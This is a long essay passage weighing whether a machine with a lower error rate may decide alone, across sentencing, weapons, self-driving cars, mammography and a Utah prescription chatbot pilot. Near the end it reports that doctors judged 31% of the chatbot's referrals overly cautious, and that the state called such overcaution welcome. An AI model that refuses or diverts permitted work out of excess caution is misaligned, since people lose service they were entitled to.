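Suppose judges give the wrong sentence in 10% of criminal cases and a machine would do so in 2%. Suppose also that everyone agrees which sentences are wrong, the machine leaves no group worse off, and the figures will hold in court. Many people would still object to letting the machine send someone to prison. The first four premises of the argument from lower error rates are true in this case, so the only one in doubt is the fifth, which says that nothing besides error bears on whether the machine may decide alone.

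### Someone to answer for the sentence

Suppose a machine gives a woman eight years for a crime that deserves two. If a judge had done this, she could blame the judge. But the engineers who built the machine didn't choose her sentence and may have had no way to foresee it. The officials who bought the machine had test results showing that it worked well. Punishing the machine itself makes no sense. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which a machine that learns does harm and nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame.

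*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, adds the practical worry that a decision by software often "seems to be made by no one", which makes it harder to dispute than a decision by a known person.

A government can close part of this gap by making one official answerable in advance for all the machine's sentences, with a duty to explain the woman's sentence, correct it and compensate her. The official might not deserve blame for her sentence, but often nobody deserves blame when a human court goes wrong either, since a careful judge can believe a convincing liar. American judges are also generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so the official might owe her more than a judge does now.

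The need for someone to be accountable is therefore a good reason not to use the machine until the law has assigned that responsibility, but it doesn't show that a person must choose each criminal sentence. Human review is often weak, so a judge who signed whatever the machine proposed might be accountable only formally.

### Reasons for the sentence

The woman will also want to know why she got eight years, and even an accurate machine may not provide a good reason. Suppose it has learned that serious crimes tend to produce long police reports, and it relies mostly on the number of pages. It could still be right 98% of the time, but the length of a report does not justify a prison sentence.

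In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that this objection favors human judges. He points out that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He also argues that judges' minds are opaque too, and that a machine's designers have reasons for its design, even if they settled on those reasons long before the woman's trial.

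The textbook chapter draws the opposite conclusion from the opacity of judges. It quotes Katherine Strandburg, another legal scholar, who argues that institutions demand reasons because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias. A judge's written reasons may not describe why she chose the sentence, but an appeals court can check whether they justify it. The designers' reasons don't allow that check, because they explain how the machine works in general, not why this woman got eight years. A machine that gave reasons for each sentence could meet the demand if a court could test them against the law and the evidence.

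People seem to want such reasons even when the reasons don't improve accuracy. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose among three equally accurate imaginary AI systems. The first could not explain its decisions. The second explained them truthfully but reasoned in an unfamiliar way. The third explained them truthfully and reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would. Most participants chose the third in 5 of 16 areas, including bail, medical allocation and military targeting. Its flattering description may have made it more popular. All three options were machines, so the survey shows a wish for humanlike reasoning rather than for a human decision.

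### A chance to object

Huq takes one of his examples from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas applied for federal housing assistance, and an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The agency refused her, and no one discovered the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it.

Sometimes a system has no place to record a relevant fact. The textbook chapter describes a program that assessed whether sick people qualified for a caregiver paid by the state. One question was whether the person had any foot problems. An assessor answered no for one person because that person was an amputee. The form had no field for that explanation, though anyone who heard it would see that the answer was absurd.

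Huq replies that a right of appeal may do more harm than good, because people with bad claims will appeal too. Suppose a program refuses 10,000 applications, 200 of them wrongly, and 1,000 applicants appeal, including 100 of those wrongly refused. If the reviewers approve 80 of those 100 but also 90 of the other 900, they correct 80 errors and make 90 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 210. Huq also cites an estimate that the differences between judges' sentences doubled after 2005, when the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion by making the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. He would rather have experts audit the program and correct its data, which would help every later applicant.

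That is a strong argument against assuming that appeals reduce errors, but it treats all errors as equally bad. In the example, reviewers corrected 80 wrongful refusals but introduced 90 wrongful approvals. If refusing a family that needs a home is at least 13% worse than housing one that doesn't qualify, the appeals did more good than harm, leaving aside what they cost to run. An audit next year would not help Catherine Taylor, who needs somewhere to live now. Appeals also reveal which records are wrong, so an agency could use them to improve the program.

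A right to object is not quite a right to a human reviewer. Taylor needed a reviewer who could understand her evidence and change the result, and at the time only a person could do that. A language model may now be able to work out why an amputee has no foot problems, and if it could also reverse the decision, it would meet much of this objection.

### Punishment without a person

The philosopher Antony Duff describes punishment as a kind of communication, in which a community tells an offender that what he did was wrong. If Duff is right, a prison sentence that no person has considered may lack something even when its length is right. A railway's automatic apology for a late train is similar, because the wording and the refund can both be correct although nobody at the company knows that the train was late, let alone regrets it.

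A defender of the machine can answer that a community condemns crimes through its laws. Legislators choose the penalties, and when they make a sentence mandatory, the judge has nothing to decide. Huq adds that human courts can be humiliating. A stranger may discuss a defendant's failings in public and judge him in a few minutes, perhaps out of prejudice or dislike. Some defendants might feel that an impersonal machine respected them more.

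Offenders could also choose between a machine and a judge. If the machine had a 2% risk of giving a wrong sentence and the judge had a 10% risk, one offender might choose the machine, while another might accept the higher risk to have a judge listen to her. Offering this choice wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the community owes it to the victim, or to itself, not to leave condemnation to a machine.

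This objection, however strong, applies only to decisions that condemn someone. Reading a mammogram or braking for a pedestrian does not, so the fifth premise could be true of those decisions and false of prison sentences.

### Huq and Coglianese

Huq notes that people choose a machine's goal, data and design, so in one sense no decision is wholly automatic. He concludes that a right to a human decision must mean a right to have a person involved after the machine has classified someone. He finds no justification for giving everyone this right in greater accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning or the effects on society.

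Huq concedes that statistical evidence is worse for punishing past acts than for predicting future ones. Suppose 1,000 people are in a stadium and 980 of them got in without paying. A court that convicted all 1,000 would have an error rate of only 2%, but it would give nobody a reason to buy a ticket, because it would convict them either way. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest rather than the defendant's, and that a machine can also use evidence about individuals. The first reply is weaker, because the 20 people who paid surely have a complaint of their own.

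Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. The machine would have to use sound data, meet industry standards and comply with the law on due process, privacy and equality.

In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese agrees with nearly all of this. He reads Huq as arguing that people should have a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. He goes further than Huq by predicting that people may one day demand machine decisions as a right. Some people now wait years for an official to decide their case. He notes that eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers with an automated tool, and that customers who use it are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute.

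Both men think that critics have to compare machines with real officials, who are often slow, biased and hard to understand. Both make an exception for decisions about fundamental values. Huq writes that machines can't make decisions with an ethical element now or "in the foreseeable future". He wrote this before language models could argue about ethics at length, but fluent arguments don't show that a model's values are right.

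Huq and Coglianese argue convincingly against a general right to a human decision, but a person could still have a right to one in particular matters, such as prison. They also don't defend the fifth premise as it stands. In their view, a better decision must respect due process, privacy and equality as well as have a lower error rate. If due process includes reasons and a hearing, a more accurate machine that offers neither might not make better decisions.

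### Article 22

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't depend on error rates, so a bank whose program never misjudged a borrower would still have to comply. Article 22 wouldn't cover the sentencing machine, because criminal justice falls under a separate directive.

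The right has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract with the person, or one the person has explicitly consented to. In both cases the person can still ask for human intervention, put forward their point of view and contest the result. National or EU law can also authorize automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the right broadly. In the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise companies could avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another follow it.

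In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had actually used their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. In practice, these judgments do more to secure reasons and a chance to object than to put a person in charge of the decision.

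In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace the article's right against solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. It would also let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could make it. Without this change, a bank that could hire loan officers might struggle to show that automation was necessary.

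The EU's data protection authorities want to keep the general prohibition. In their press release, EDPB and EDPS (2026) called for clarifications to make the changes "meaningful and legally sound". The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, partly adopted their position. A May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the words "right not to be subject" but also kept the Commission's point that a company may automate a decision that a person could have made.

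The Council agreed its position on the whole package on October 21, 2026. Parliament should agree its own in February, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The two can't begin negotiating until it does (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until they reach a deal, the present Article 22 remains in force.

### Autonomous weapons

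All of these objections are most serious when a machine decides whom to kill. But the case for using the machine is also strongest there if it would kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than people. A robot needn't shoot first to protect itself, because its army can accept losing it. It feels no fear, and no anger over a friend's death, and it could report soldiers who commit crimes. Arkin cited a 2006 American military survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants and fewer than half agreed that all noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. He claimed only that robots could do better than this, not that they would be perfect. He has supported a moratorium on such weapons until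 they meet that standard.

This was a forecast, and no public record comparable to Waymo's shows how often autonomous weapons hit the wrong people. Enemies will also try to deceive these weapons, whereas pedestrians rarely try to deceive a car. But if Arkin is right, and soldiers in some war would wrongly kill 100 civilians where robots would kill 40, anyone who rejects the fifth premise must accept 60 more wrongful deaths.

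In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow objected that nobody could be responsible for those 40 deaths. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers can't fairly be blamed if they warned that it might choose wrong targets, its commander can't be blamed if the machine made the choice itself, and nobody can punish the aircraft. He thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so using the weapon would be wrong.

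Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in 2016 that the important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. Armies already use shells that sometimes go astray. If engineers have made a shell reliable and a commander fires it with proper care, it may kill a civilian without anyone deserving blame. A robot that puts civilians at less risk than the alternatives could be acceptable for the same reason. Commanders can also base the decision to send a robot somewhere on its known error rate, and answer for that decision. This seems a good reply if armies test the robots and limit where they operate, but a poor one for a weapon that its users don't understand.

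A second objection concerns dignity. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow argued that even in war a killer must recognize the enemy as a person, and that an army which leaves the killing to robots fails to do so. If this argument condemns robots, it seems to condemn landmines and long-range missiles too, since they also kill people whom nobody has looked at. Many civilians would presumably also think an army respected them more if it chose the weapon less likely to kill them.

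Huq mentions a German judgment that seems to support the objection. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground. The court held that this would treat the passengers as mere objects. The judgment shows that a killing can be impermissible even if it means fewer deaths overall. But a government minister would have given the order, so the wrong didn't come from leaving the decision to a machine.

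A better example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War and later described seeing an enemy soldier run along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, because he saw the man as a fellow creature. Shooting him would have been lawful, so a robot that fired would have made no error, and neither would a robot that killed a thousand such men. If wars are less terrible because soldiers sometimes hold their fire, error rates can't measure what would be lost by replacing them with robots. Huq would answer that nobody has a right to mercy. That may be true, but a government could still prefer to fight with people who are capable of it. It is much harder to say whether it should do so if 60 more civilians would die as a result, and soldiers' feelings also lead to massacres.

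Governments have not agreed on any rules specific to autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty. More than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate it within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal. The talks failed on November 21 after Russia objected, according to a *Guardian* report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American opposition as well.

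NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the parties to the convention gave themselves two years to propose rules, which could be binding or optional. The convention has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years. For now, only the general laws of war apply to autonomous weapons.

### Deciding what counts as an error

People disagree about which sentences are wrong, although the sentencing example began by supposing that they agree. One judge may think that a sentence should match how much the offender is to blame, and another that it should prevent as much crime as possible. The first might give a 19-year-old car thief six months, and the second might give him two years because young thieves often reoffend. If a machine gives him two years, it makes an error by the first judge's standard but not by the second's. Over many cases, its error rate could be 40% by the first standard and 2% by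 the second.

A biopsy can settle a disagreement between a radiologist and a program about a mammogram, but no such test can settle a dispute between two judges who disagree about what a criminal sentence is for. Whoever chooses the standard for a correct sentence has already made a large part of the decision, and the machine's error rate can't show whether they chose well.

The textbook chapter gives examples from outside the courts. A college might automate admissions with a program that predicts applicants' grades. Even if the predictions were very accurate, the program could choose badly, since it would favor people who take easy classes and ignore what applicants might contribute to college life. One health system chose patients for extra care using a program that predicted how much each patient would cost. Because Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, the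 program underestimated their needs. That was a mistake if the health system wanted to help the sickest people, but if it only wanted to save money, the program may have worked as intended, and the objection is to the goal. The bail program raised a similar question, since it could count a judge's mercy toward a mother as an error.

Automation can make these choices easier to see. The chapter cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which gave veterans priority over households especially burdened by rent. The authorities rarely explained why, although helping those households seems closer to the program's purpose. To train a machine, they would have had to state their goal, and citizens could then have debated it.

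Perhaps a legislature should choose the goal and let the machine apply it. This works well for a clear rule, such as an income limit for a benefit, but less well when people discover what they value by deciding difficult cases. A machine trained on the sentences of English judges in 1950 would have sent men to prison for having sex with other men, and by those judges' standards it would have made few errors. Parliament changed that law in 1967 and could have changed a machine's instructions too. Huq similarly argues that institutions other than courts can revise the law. But someone still has to notice that the old standard is wrong, and measuring how well the machine meets that standard won't reveal this.

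Weapons raise both kinds of question. Whether a person is carrying a rifle is a matter of fact, and an army could measure how often a robot gets it wrong. But the laws of war also forbid attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military advantage. Experienced officers can disagree about how many civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying a particular bridge, even when neither has misread the facts. Arkin's claim that robots would make fewer errors is therefore much clearer for the first question than for the second.

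Leaders of AI companies argued over a much larger version of this problem in November 2026. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta publicly defended keeping people in charge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Newsweek that it was "absurd" to suggest he favored giving up human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. A car's passengers choose where it goes, and nearly everyone agrees that it should get there without hitting anyone. An AI that governed would have to choose among goals on which citizens disagree, so there could be no measure of its error rate that all of them would accept.

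## What regulators require besides a lower error rate

Governments have had to write rules for machines that act alone while people still disagree about when to allow them. Germany's transport ministry, among the first to try, appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, which published 20 rules in June 2017. Under one of them, the state can justify licensing an automated driving system only if the system is expected to cause less harm than human drivers, "in other words a positive balance of risks". This condition is now usually called a positive risk balance. The German version is slightly stricter than Koopman and Widen's, which allows equal harm.

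The word "unless" makes the balance necessary but not sufficient for approval. The commission also wanted official licensing and monitoring. It banned programming a car to choose between victims by age or sex, and it refused to allow offsetting one victim against another, much as Germany's Constitutional Court had in the hijacked plane case. It also said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who have no part in them. That rule would prohibit shifting some risks onto uninvolved people, though it is unclear how much added risk to a pedestrian counts as a sacrifice.

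The commission thought that introducing driverless cars could be ethically required if they would prevent harm, but that a legal duty to use them would be questionable. Bhargava and Berkey are less worried about compulsion and would let the state phase out human driving.

The commission wrote these rules as advice to a ministry. It didn't specify which human drivers to compare the cars with, how much less harm was enough, or how to measure the reduction before the cars were on the road.

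### Two aims in British law

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them, which is known as a positive risk balance. The transport secretary must consider the principles before authorizing a vehicle, and must report each year on how authorized vehicles perform.

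A driverless vehicle can drive as safely as a careful and competent human without making roads safer. Suppose a town's taxi drivers are careful and competent and crash three times per million miles. If driverless taxis with the same crash rate replace only the human taxis, the town has as many crashes as before. If low fares also make people travel 20% farther by taxi, it has more. The maker controls how the car drives, but whether roads become safer also depends on who uses the car and what they would have done otherwise.

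In June 2026 the British government published draft principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles*. The Act would allow a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver, but the government proposes to require only a standard equal to that driver's. It argues that this already requires better than average driving. It also wants to match the UN's rules, because a stricter British standard would create extra work for developers and delay any safety benefits. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favored the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it.

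Waymo's NIEON model describes a driver more attentive than any real one and provides numerical results, though only for emergencies. The government is therefore not quite right when it adds that nobody has defined or measured a higher standard.

The draft has ten principles about behavior, because people describe good driving by what drivers do. Vehicles should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and behave predictably. They should interact safely with vulnerable road users and emergency services, and drive themselves only within the limits of their design. They should make roads safer for everyone, without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. Under the last principle, developers who compare a vehicle with human drivers should choose unimpaired, undistracted, law-abiding British drivers in comparable places.

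The government expects that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. That inference works fairly well for people. A learner who handles roundabouts and cyclists for 40 minutes can almost certainly tell that someone is lying under the car, so the examiner doesn't need to test for that. Cruise's robotaxi could handle ordinary traffic but still dragged a pedestrian along the street. A test of behavior therefore has to cover a much wider range of situations for a machine than for a person, including some that no examiner would think to test in a person.

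Some respondents wanted a numerical target instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but the government declined to set one. Early British fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, police records are unreliable in some regions, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle has been authorized. A target for deaths would be the hardest to check. Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion miles, less than half the American rate, so a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it does better. But injuries are far more common, and the government already has to report on the fleet every year. It could leave numbers out of the authorization test and still set a target for injuries once the fleet has driven enough miles to check it.

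### The UN rules

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the rules come in two versions. One is a binding regulation for places that approve vehicles before sale, including the European Union and Japan. The other is a technical standard for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China. It has no legal force until a country adopts it, so the UN rules don't yet bind Waymo in California. The British government expects the binding version to take effect in early 2027.

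Both versions require the car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but neither sets a number. The manufacturer has to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk in the conditions it was built for.

Suppose a company claims that its car can safely handle lane closures on freeways. It might argue that the car recognizes cones and barriers, slows down in time, and merges or leaves the road. As evidence, it offers 10,000 simulated closures, 300 on a test track, and 50 on real roads with a person ready to take over. An inspector can ask whether any of the closures were at night in the rain, or whether a police officer ever waved the car through against the signs. The inspector couldn't learn this from an injury rate, which doesn't show how many closures the car has encountered.

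The strength of the evidence depends on the quality of the tests. If the simulated cones are always upright, 10,000 successes are little evidence that the car can handle a cone that a truck has knocked over. The UN rules therefore set credibility criteria for test environments, including virtual ones, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. A larger weakness is that the company writes the safety case and wants it to succeed. A safety case that left out the risk of a person being trapped under the car could still look complete to everyone who read it.

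The rules also require an audited safety management system, meaning the procedures by which a company finds hazards, tests changes and deals with its suppliers. An auditor might ask who can block a software update, and what happened the last time someone tried. The audit matters because a crash record may reflect software the company has already replaced. The rules also assume that a car won't learn from its own driving in ways that change how it drives. Otherwise each car could gradually come to drive differently from the version that passed the tests.

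Once a car is on sale, it must record data about its driving, and the manufacturer must report serious events promptly and send safety figures every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency maneuvers and driving outside the approved conditions among the reportable events. The regulator would therefore learn of near misses, which don't appear in an injury rate. The cars must also allow remote shutdown. This helps when a fault affects a whole fleet, but a careless shutdown could leave hundreds of cars stopped in the street, as happened in Wuhan.

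The British and UN requirements address different premises of the argument from lower error rates:

| Requirement | Premise |
|---|---|
| Tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads | 1. The machine's error rate is lower |
| A careful and competent driver as the standard | 2. The human in the comparison is the right one |
| Safer roads overall, with no disproportionate risk to any group (UK) | 3. The error rate counts the harms that matter |
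| Reports of dangerous events that hurt nobody (UN) | 3. The error rate counts the harms that matter |
| Audited safety management, no learning on the road, monitoring | 4. The measured rate will hold in use |
| Detailed logs that help establish responsibility (UN) | 5. Nothing besides error matters |

Premise 5 gets the least attention. The British draft, for example, leaves out explainability because the government thinks other rules can deal with it better. That seems reasonable for braking and steering, which don't pass judgment on anyone, as long as investigators can find out what went wrong after a crash.

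### The cost of waiting, modeled

None of these rules settles how much safer than human drivers a driverless car should be before it goes on sale. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate what would be lost by requiring a large safety margin. They compared allowing driverless cars in the United States once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

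Nobody knew how soon the cars would reach each level of safety, how quickly they would replace human driving or how much they would improve after going on sale, so Kalra and Groves ran their model for hundreds of possible futures. They assumed that companies learn from real driving, so earlier sales could bring earlier improvements. In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly every future, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. Over several decades, it saved more lives in all of them, with the largest differences exceeding half a million.

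A much simpler model shows where such large numbers come from. Suppose human drivers alone would kill 400,000 people per decade. Each cell in the table gives the share of miles that driverless cars drive and how much safer they are than human drivers.

| | First decade | Second decade | Third decade | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 10% safer | 10% of miles, 10% safer | 40% of miles, 50% safer | 80% of miles, 90% safer | 372,000 |
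| Wait for 90% safer | None | 10% of miles, 90% safer | 40% of miles, 90% safer | 180,000 |

Starting early saves 192,000 more lives, but it saves only 4,000 lives in the first decade, when the cars are 10% safer. Nearly all the gain comes later, because early sales lead to more of the cars being on the road in later decades. If people adopted the better cars quickly enough that they drove 40% of miles in the second decade and 80% in the third, waiting would save 432,000 lives and be the better policy. So the result depends much more on whether a delay slows adoption for decades than on the initial 10% safety advantage. A delay probably would slow adoption somewhat, since people keep cars for many years and factories take time to build.

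### Objections to a small margin

Early self-driving cars may be worse than their makers think. If they are 50% more dangerous than human drivers in the first decade, they will cause 20,000 extra deaths in that decade instead of saving 4,000 lives. Starting early would still save 348,000 lives on balance if everything else in the table stays the same. But the 20,000 would die for the benefit of people on the road ten or twenty years later, which is a large transfer of risk. Few regulators would approve a drug worse than the existing treatment just because selling it would help the company develop a better one.

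Early deaths could also turn the public against the cars. Suppose a series of terrible crashes leads to a ban for the whole second decade, and the cars return in the third decade with 10% of miles, by then 90% safer. Starting early would then save only 40,000 lives, far fewer than waiting. Assuming waiting carries no such risk, a regulator who cares only about the total should still start early unless a ban is more than about 58% likely. A backlash is quite possible, since Chinese officials suspended new permits after the Wuhan failure even though no one was hurt. But a ten-year ban seems much less likely than 58%.

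A stronger objection is that nobody can measure a 10% margin in deaths. Suppose human drivers would have N deaths over some distance and a fleet should have 10% fewer. The difference is 0.1N, while chance alone makes the count vary by about √N. For the fleet to have an 80% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence, the difference has to be about 2.44 times √N:

0.1N ≈ 2.44√N, so N ≈ 600.

At the American rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, 600 deaths correspond to about 50 billion miles. Waymo's cars would need about 240 years to drive that far at 4 million miles a week. No regulator could therefore rely on counting deaths to carry out a policy of allowing cars once they are 10% less deadly.

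Injury rates are easier to compare, because people driving where Waymo operates would have 600 injury crashes in about 160 million miles, and Waymo has already driven more than that. But the result depends on the choice of human baseline. Using the lower San Francisco baseline described earlier would cut the expected number of human injury crashes across Waymo's five areas by more than a third. A fleet that seemed 10% safer than people with one defensible baseline would seem much more dangerous with another.

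Koopman argues for a large safety factor because a driverless car's death rate is uncertain before it goes on sale. Its maker has to predict the rate from simulations and limited driving, and the human rate is uncertain too. Engineers similarly design a bridge to carry several times the load they expect, because they may have misjudged the steel, the traffic or the wind. If the predicted rate is one-tenth of the human rate and the true rate is five times the prediction, the car still kills half as many people as human drivers do. If the prediction is only 10% below the human rate, a true rate 12% above the prediction makes the car more dangerous than human drivers.

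Koopman's argument applies best to predictions, and Kalra and Groves' to the harm from acting on them too late. A regulator can act on both arguments by limiting how many cars a company may run at first. A few hundred cars can do limited damage if the prediction is wrong, but they still give the company experience and the public a record to examine. Waymo grew roughly in this way, and it now has 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the streets it covers. That is above the 75% that Kalra and Groves treated as a strict threshold, although their threshold was for deaths. Regulators should apply a large safety factor to a new company with no such record and limit it to a small fleet at first.

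### A mammogram with no radiologist

On September 2, 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced that it had European certification for software that can report some mammograms as normal without a radiologist's review. Vara says it is the first company to get this clearance for breast screening, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). The software is a class IIb device, the second-highest of the EU's four risk classes. It may clear only scans it rates as clearly normal, and radiologists read all the others.

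The certificate followed years of use in German screening, including the PRAIM study. Radiologists still read every scan in that study, so the certificate relies partly on an estimate of how the software would perform alone.

Because Vara's software is limited to normal scans, it can't by itself call a healthy woman back for a needless biopsy. The only mistake it can make alone is to miss a cancer, which harms the patient. New Zealand's accident insurer planned a similar limit for its claims program, but a mistake there would cost only the insurer. Missed cancers should be rare among clearly normal scans, and radiologists miss cancers too, but the software still needs close monitoring.

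Vara's monitoring system tracks changes in the scanners, daily performance signals, and the rates of detected cancers and recalls at each site. If a measure moves outside its limits, the system can stop the software from clearing scans there and send them all back to radiologists. This addresses premise 4 directly, and better than most companies do.

The detection rate will be slow to reveal a problem, though. A site that screens 2,000 women a month and normally finds 6.7 cancers per 1,000 would expect about 13 a month. If the software began wrongly clearing a tenth of those cancers, the site would find about 12. As with road deaths, reliably detecting a 10% change takes about 600 expected cases, or almost four years at this site. Other signals are much faster. If a new scanner raised the share of scans rated normal from 57% to 70%, a site reading 100 scans a day could notice within a couple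 of days. But a fault that affected only one rare kind of tumor would barely change that share, and the site might learn of it only when women came back with symptoms.

Suspending the software also requires enough radiologists to take over. If the software clears 57% of scans and then stops, the radiologists' reading load more than doubles. A hospital that has cut staff because of the lighter load can't easily return to the old system, and may be tempted to set loose limits for when the software must be suspended.

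### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is taking a different approach to autonomy. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began offering residents an AI chatbot that renews existing prescriptions. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms a patient's identity, asks about medical history and checks a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new prescription, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

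State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to refill prescriptions on its own. Utah waived its own rules for the trial, and the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The state describes a plan with three phases. In the first, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the chatbot can send the order itself, and a doctor reviews it soon afterward. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors would check only 10% of cases in the second phase, which would be a much larger step from the first.

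The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had begun, and on April 20, 2026, it recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The board argued that each renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient, because the dose may need changing, a new drug may interact with the old one, or the medicine may no longer work. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". A count of dangerous renewals would miss this harm, since each renewal might look acceptable on its own.

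The state declined the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that doctors were still reviewing every order, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They noted that the board's role was advisory and invited it to examine the results. This answered the concern about the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to later phases. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

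### What the first five months show

The latest published results cover the pilot's first five months. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

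The doctors considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. The state wrote that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

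These are rates of agreement, not error rates. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about dizziness, the doctor wouldn't know about it. The software also had two chances to pass under the 97% figure, because a second doctor looked only at renewals the first had questioned. If the first doctor wrongly approved a renewal, perhaps through automation bias, nobody in this process would have caught it. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could help if the evaluators check patients' records or ask patients what happened to them.

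It is also unclear which human to compare the chatbot with. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board, State of Utah officials report that doctors agree with the chatbot about as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is useful, but both doctors may be working from the same incomplete file. A family doctor who has known the patient for years has more information. But many renewals come from a busy doctor answering an email, and some patients can't see a doctor at all. In *Utah's Experiment with AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello points out that many people face physical or financial barriers to a visit, and thinks the pilot deserves careful analysis rather than dismissal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) covers part of this question by comparing access to a patient's full health record with the information doctors ordinarily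 have when they renew a prescription.

To leave the first phase, the chatbot must complete 250 renewals within a group of medications, and the state must approve the move. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the threshold used to be 250 renewals in total, so the new rule is much stricter. But 250 is still a small sample for detecting rare harms. Even if none of the 250 renewals had a serious error, that would only rule out serious error rates above about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. A program with a 0.5% rate would have about a 29% chance of completing 250 renewals without a serious error, and it would make about 500 such errors over 100,000 renewals.

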